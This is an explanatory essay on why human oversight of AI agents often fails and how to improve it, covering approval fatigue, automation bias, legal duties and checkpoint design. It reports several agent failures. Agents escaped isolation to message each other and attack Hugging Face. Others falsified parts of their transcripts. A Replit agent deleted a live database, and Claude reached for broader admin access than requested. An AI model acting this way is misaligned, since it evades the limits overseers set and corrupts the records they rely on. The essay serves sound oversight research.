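Even easy checks take time, and AI systems can produce more work than people have time to check. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, could exploit flaws in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One person spending 30 seconds on each message or file would need about 580 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read them all. The agents produced them in about five days, so keeping up would have taken about five people reading day and night.

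Besides the messages, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Each transcript was extremely long, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the record.

Overseers don't need to read everything, and most uses of AI produce far less activity than people can attend to. But people pay less attention to each item when a machine is usually right or when requests keep coming.

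### Trusting a machine over the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

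| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the whole image each time, so they did not lack information. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns includes any help from correct suggestions. Users might stop trusting a real product that made this many mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

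Similar behaviour occurs outside medicine. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object on the road.

### Approving without looking

Approval fatigue occurs when people have to approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention to them. Some of the best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to require approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Such a high rate could be reasonable, since most commands are safe.

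Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Using both checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

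Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. The test also used only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the classifier would block safe ones. Still, the testers missed so many clearly dangerous commands that these objections probably don't justify asking users to approve every action.

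People may pay more attention to larger choices. When Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. Some of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than safety, but they show that people read some requests before answering.

Careless approvals could also affect later models. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that developers may use people's approvals as training feedback. If tired overseers approve any confident, readable summary, training will reward such summaries whether or not the work is good. This would be another way to produce the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues described. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and have not measured it.

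### Losing skills through disuse

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade when people don't use them, and a machine usually needs help when something unusual is happening, so the person who takes over needs more skill than normal.

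The programmer also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. When an AI agent interrupts the programmer after 150 commands, she has had no such preparation.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens, so constant watching doesn't work. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned from controlling plants manually, which later operators would not have.

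*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a recent Polish study of how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent before the doctors began using AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. A comparison over time can't rule out causes other than AI use, such as a change in patients.

AI may affect trainees differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so this is weak evidence. Both findings could be right if AI teaches beginners what to look for but gives experienced doctors less reason to search for themselves.

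### When people and AI do better together

Adding a person does not always make results worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare results from different tests. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

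The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

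Combinations also did better at creating content than at choosing between options. The average gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Explanations and confidence levels from the AI did not significantly affect performance.

These experiments mostly measured average performance, but an overseer's job may be to catch a rare disaster. Suppose she reviews 10,000 decisions, wrongly overrules 100 good ones, causing 1 unit of harm each time, and stops one that would have caused 1,000 units. Her review made the decisions less accurate on average, but it was still worth having because it prevented more harm than it caused.

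Newer AI has not removed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. The AI agents may also have made undetected mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

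Much less is known about people supervising agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, or assuming code is correct if it passes its tests.

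### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as many used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Li, Liu and colleagues explain in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) that the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU has moved their start to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

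An overseer who is free to override a system may still not recognise when she should. The radiologists could disregard any suggestion, but they usually made errors when the suggestion was wrong.

Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a welfare office wants to use a program that often accuses innocent people of fraud. Requiring a caseworker to approve each accusation may satisfy the law and reassure critics. But if she approves nearly all of them, nearly as many innocent people will be harmed, and the office will have less reason to fix or abandon the program. Green wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

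The caseworker may also take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. The Straits Times cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Green's objection is strongest where nobody tests whether overseers can do the job. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, so regulators could avoid much of the problem by asking what share of errors overseers catch, rather than accepting the presence of a person as enough.

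### Helping overseers pay attention

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should give overseers' mental needs as much importance as agents' abilities. They collect many proposals, including these:

- The overseer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation.
- The agent presents related changes together instead of making dozens of separate requests, and automatic checks handle whatever requires no judgement.
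- Before an important approval, the software asks her what assumption she is relying on or what evidence would change her mind.
- Her employer plants known errors in the agent's work to see whether she catches them. If she misses them, she takes a break, changes tasks or gets more training.
- She regularly does the underlying work without AI, and shares long periods of oversight with colleagues.
- She does not benefit from approving the work, and her employer does not reward her for getting through as much as possible.

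Many of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and nobody has shown that the full set works for people overseeing AI agents. Some have drawbacks. An employer who records how quickly people approve requests could use the data to judge their productivity. Early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

Planting errors is especially useful because it measures whether oversight works. Anthropic used this method and found that its testers caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. However, Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing machine failures, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Employers could reduce this risk by telling overseers afterwards which errors were planted.

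Practice without automation has a longer history. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, and airline pilots sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. But overseers also need to check fewer things, because neither practice nor better attention would give them another 580 hours to read messages.

### Asking only at important steps

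In January 2026 Singapore published a framework for governing AI agents. According to an opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, people under this framework approve an agent's actions only at critical and irreversible steps. Technical limits keep each agent within a defined task and area, and other AI agents watch for unusual behaviour.

The timing of these approvals matters. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without permission. A person who checked the agent's work afterwards could have discovered the deletion but not prevented it.

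For long tasks, Li and colleagues offer a way to decide how often to check. Suppose each step has probability p of being right if all the earlier ones were, and the designer wants at least a chance τ that a stretch of work contains no errors before someone checks it. The longest acceptable stretch, in steps, is

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

If p is 95 per cent and τ is 50 per cent, someone should check every 13 steps. If p rises to 99 per cent, they can wait 68 steps.

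A 100-step task checked every 13 steps needs eight checks. If each check corrects a faulty stretch 99 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one check leaves an error is at most 3.8 per cent. But if overseers correct only 13.6 per cent of faulty stretches, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, that chance could be nearly 99 per cent. Changing the schedule of checks will not help much if people approve without looking.

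In the same model, a single check at the end has a 1 per cent chance of leaving an error, lower than with the eight checks. This assumes that a person can correct 100 steps as reliably as 13, and that no error has done permanent damage by then. Neither assumption is safe for a long task, so the main reasons to check earlier are to keep each review manageable and to stop irreversible actions in time.

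Someone or something also has to recognise which steps matter. Anthropic's classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Apollo Research tested the classifier with attacks meant to get past it, and improvements cut its miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Checking actions one at a time may also miss harm from a series of steps that each look safe. An AI critic, like those used in debate, could point out such a series to the overseer.

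### Limiting what an agent can do

Some limits work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent with read-only access to billing records can't change them, even if it argues confidently that it should. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up this kind of read-only access, but Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control instead, and a classifier blocked the attempt.

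Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its actions from affecting other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability. People may also be tempted to remove strict limits. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

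Limits can be faulty too. OpenAI meant to isolate its 1,200 agents, but they could all install software from the same internal store, and they used it to pass messages. Anthropic wrongly believed that its cybersecurity exercises had no internet access. Limits therefore need testing before anyone relies on them, and again when the system changes. Testing limits is probably a better use of an expert's time than approving individual commands, because one well-tested limit can cover millions of actions.

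Some failures happen too quickly for anyone to step in. Bainbridge wrote that these require a reliable automatic response. She concluded that people should not build a system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

### Whether people can be left out

Li and colleagues argue that human judgement can't be designed out of AI systems that serve people, partly because a system's own records may not show whether it is still pursuing its authorised goal. They compare this to checking a reference in a scientific paper. The reference looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so the reader has to look elsewhere. The comparison shows that a checker may need outside information, but a program could look up the reference just as well as a person.

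Their other argument is that someone must have the authority to decide what the system is for, when that purpose should change and who answers for the results. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected this. An AI system could do all the work and checking without having the right to choose its own purpose.

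This is persuasive, but it follows largely from considering only systems that serve human purposes. It does not show that a person should approve each action, or that doing so would prevent harm. Li and colleagues agree that people can automate routine checks after testing them, and that a human check may be ineffective. So their position is compatible with the evidence that people add little by approving a stream of commands.

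*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes between overseeing an AI agent by auditing its work afterwards, by monitoring it in real time and by steering it. A manager who sets an agent's goal and limits still needs some information about the agent's work to know when to change them. She could get it from samples of that work, tests with planted errors, incident reports and outside evaluators, without reading all 70,000 messages herself.
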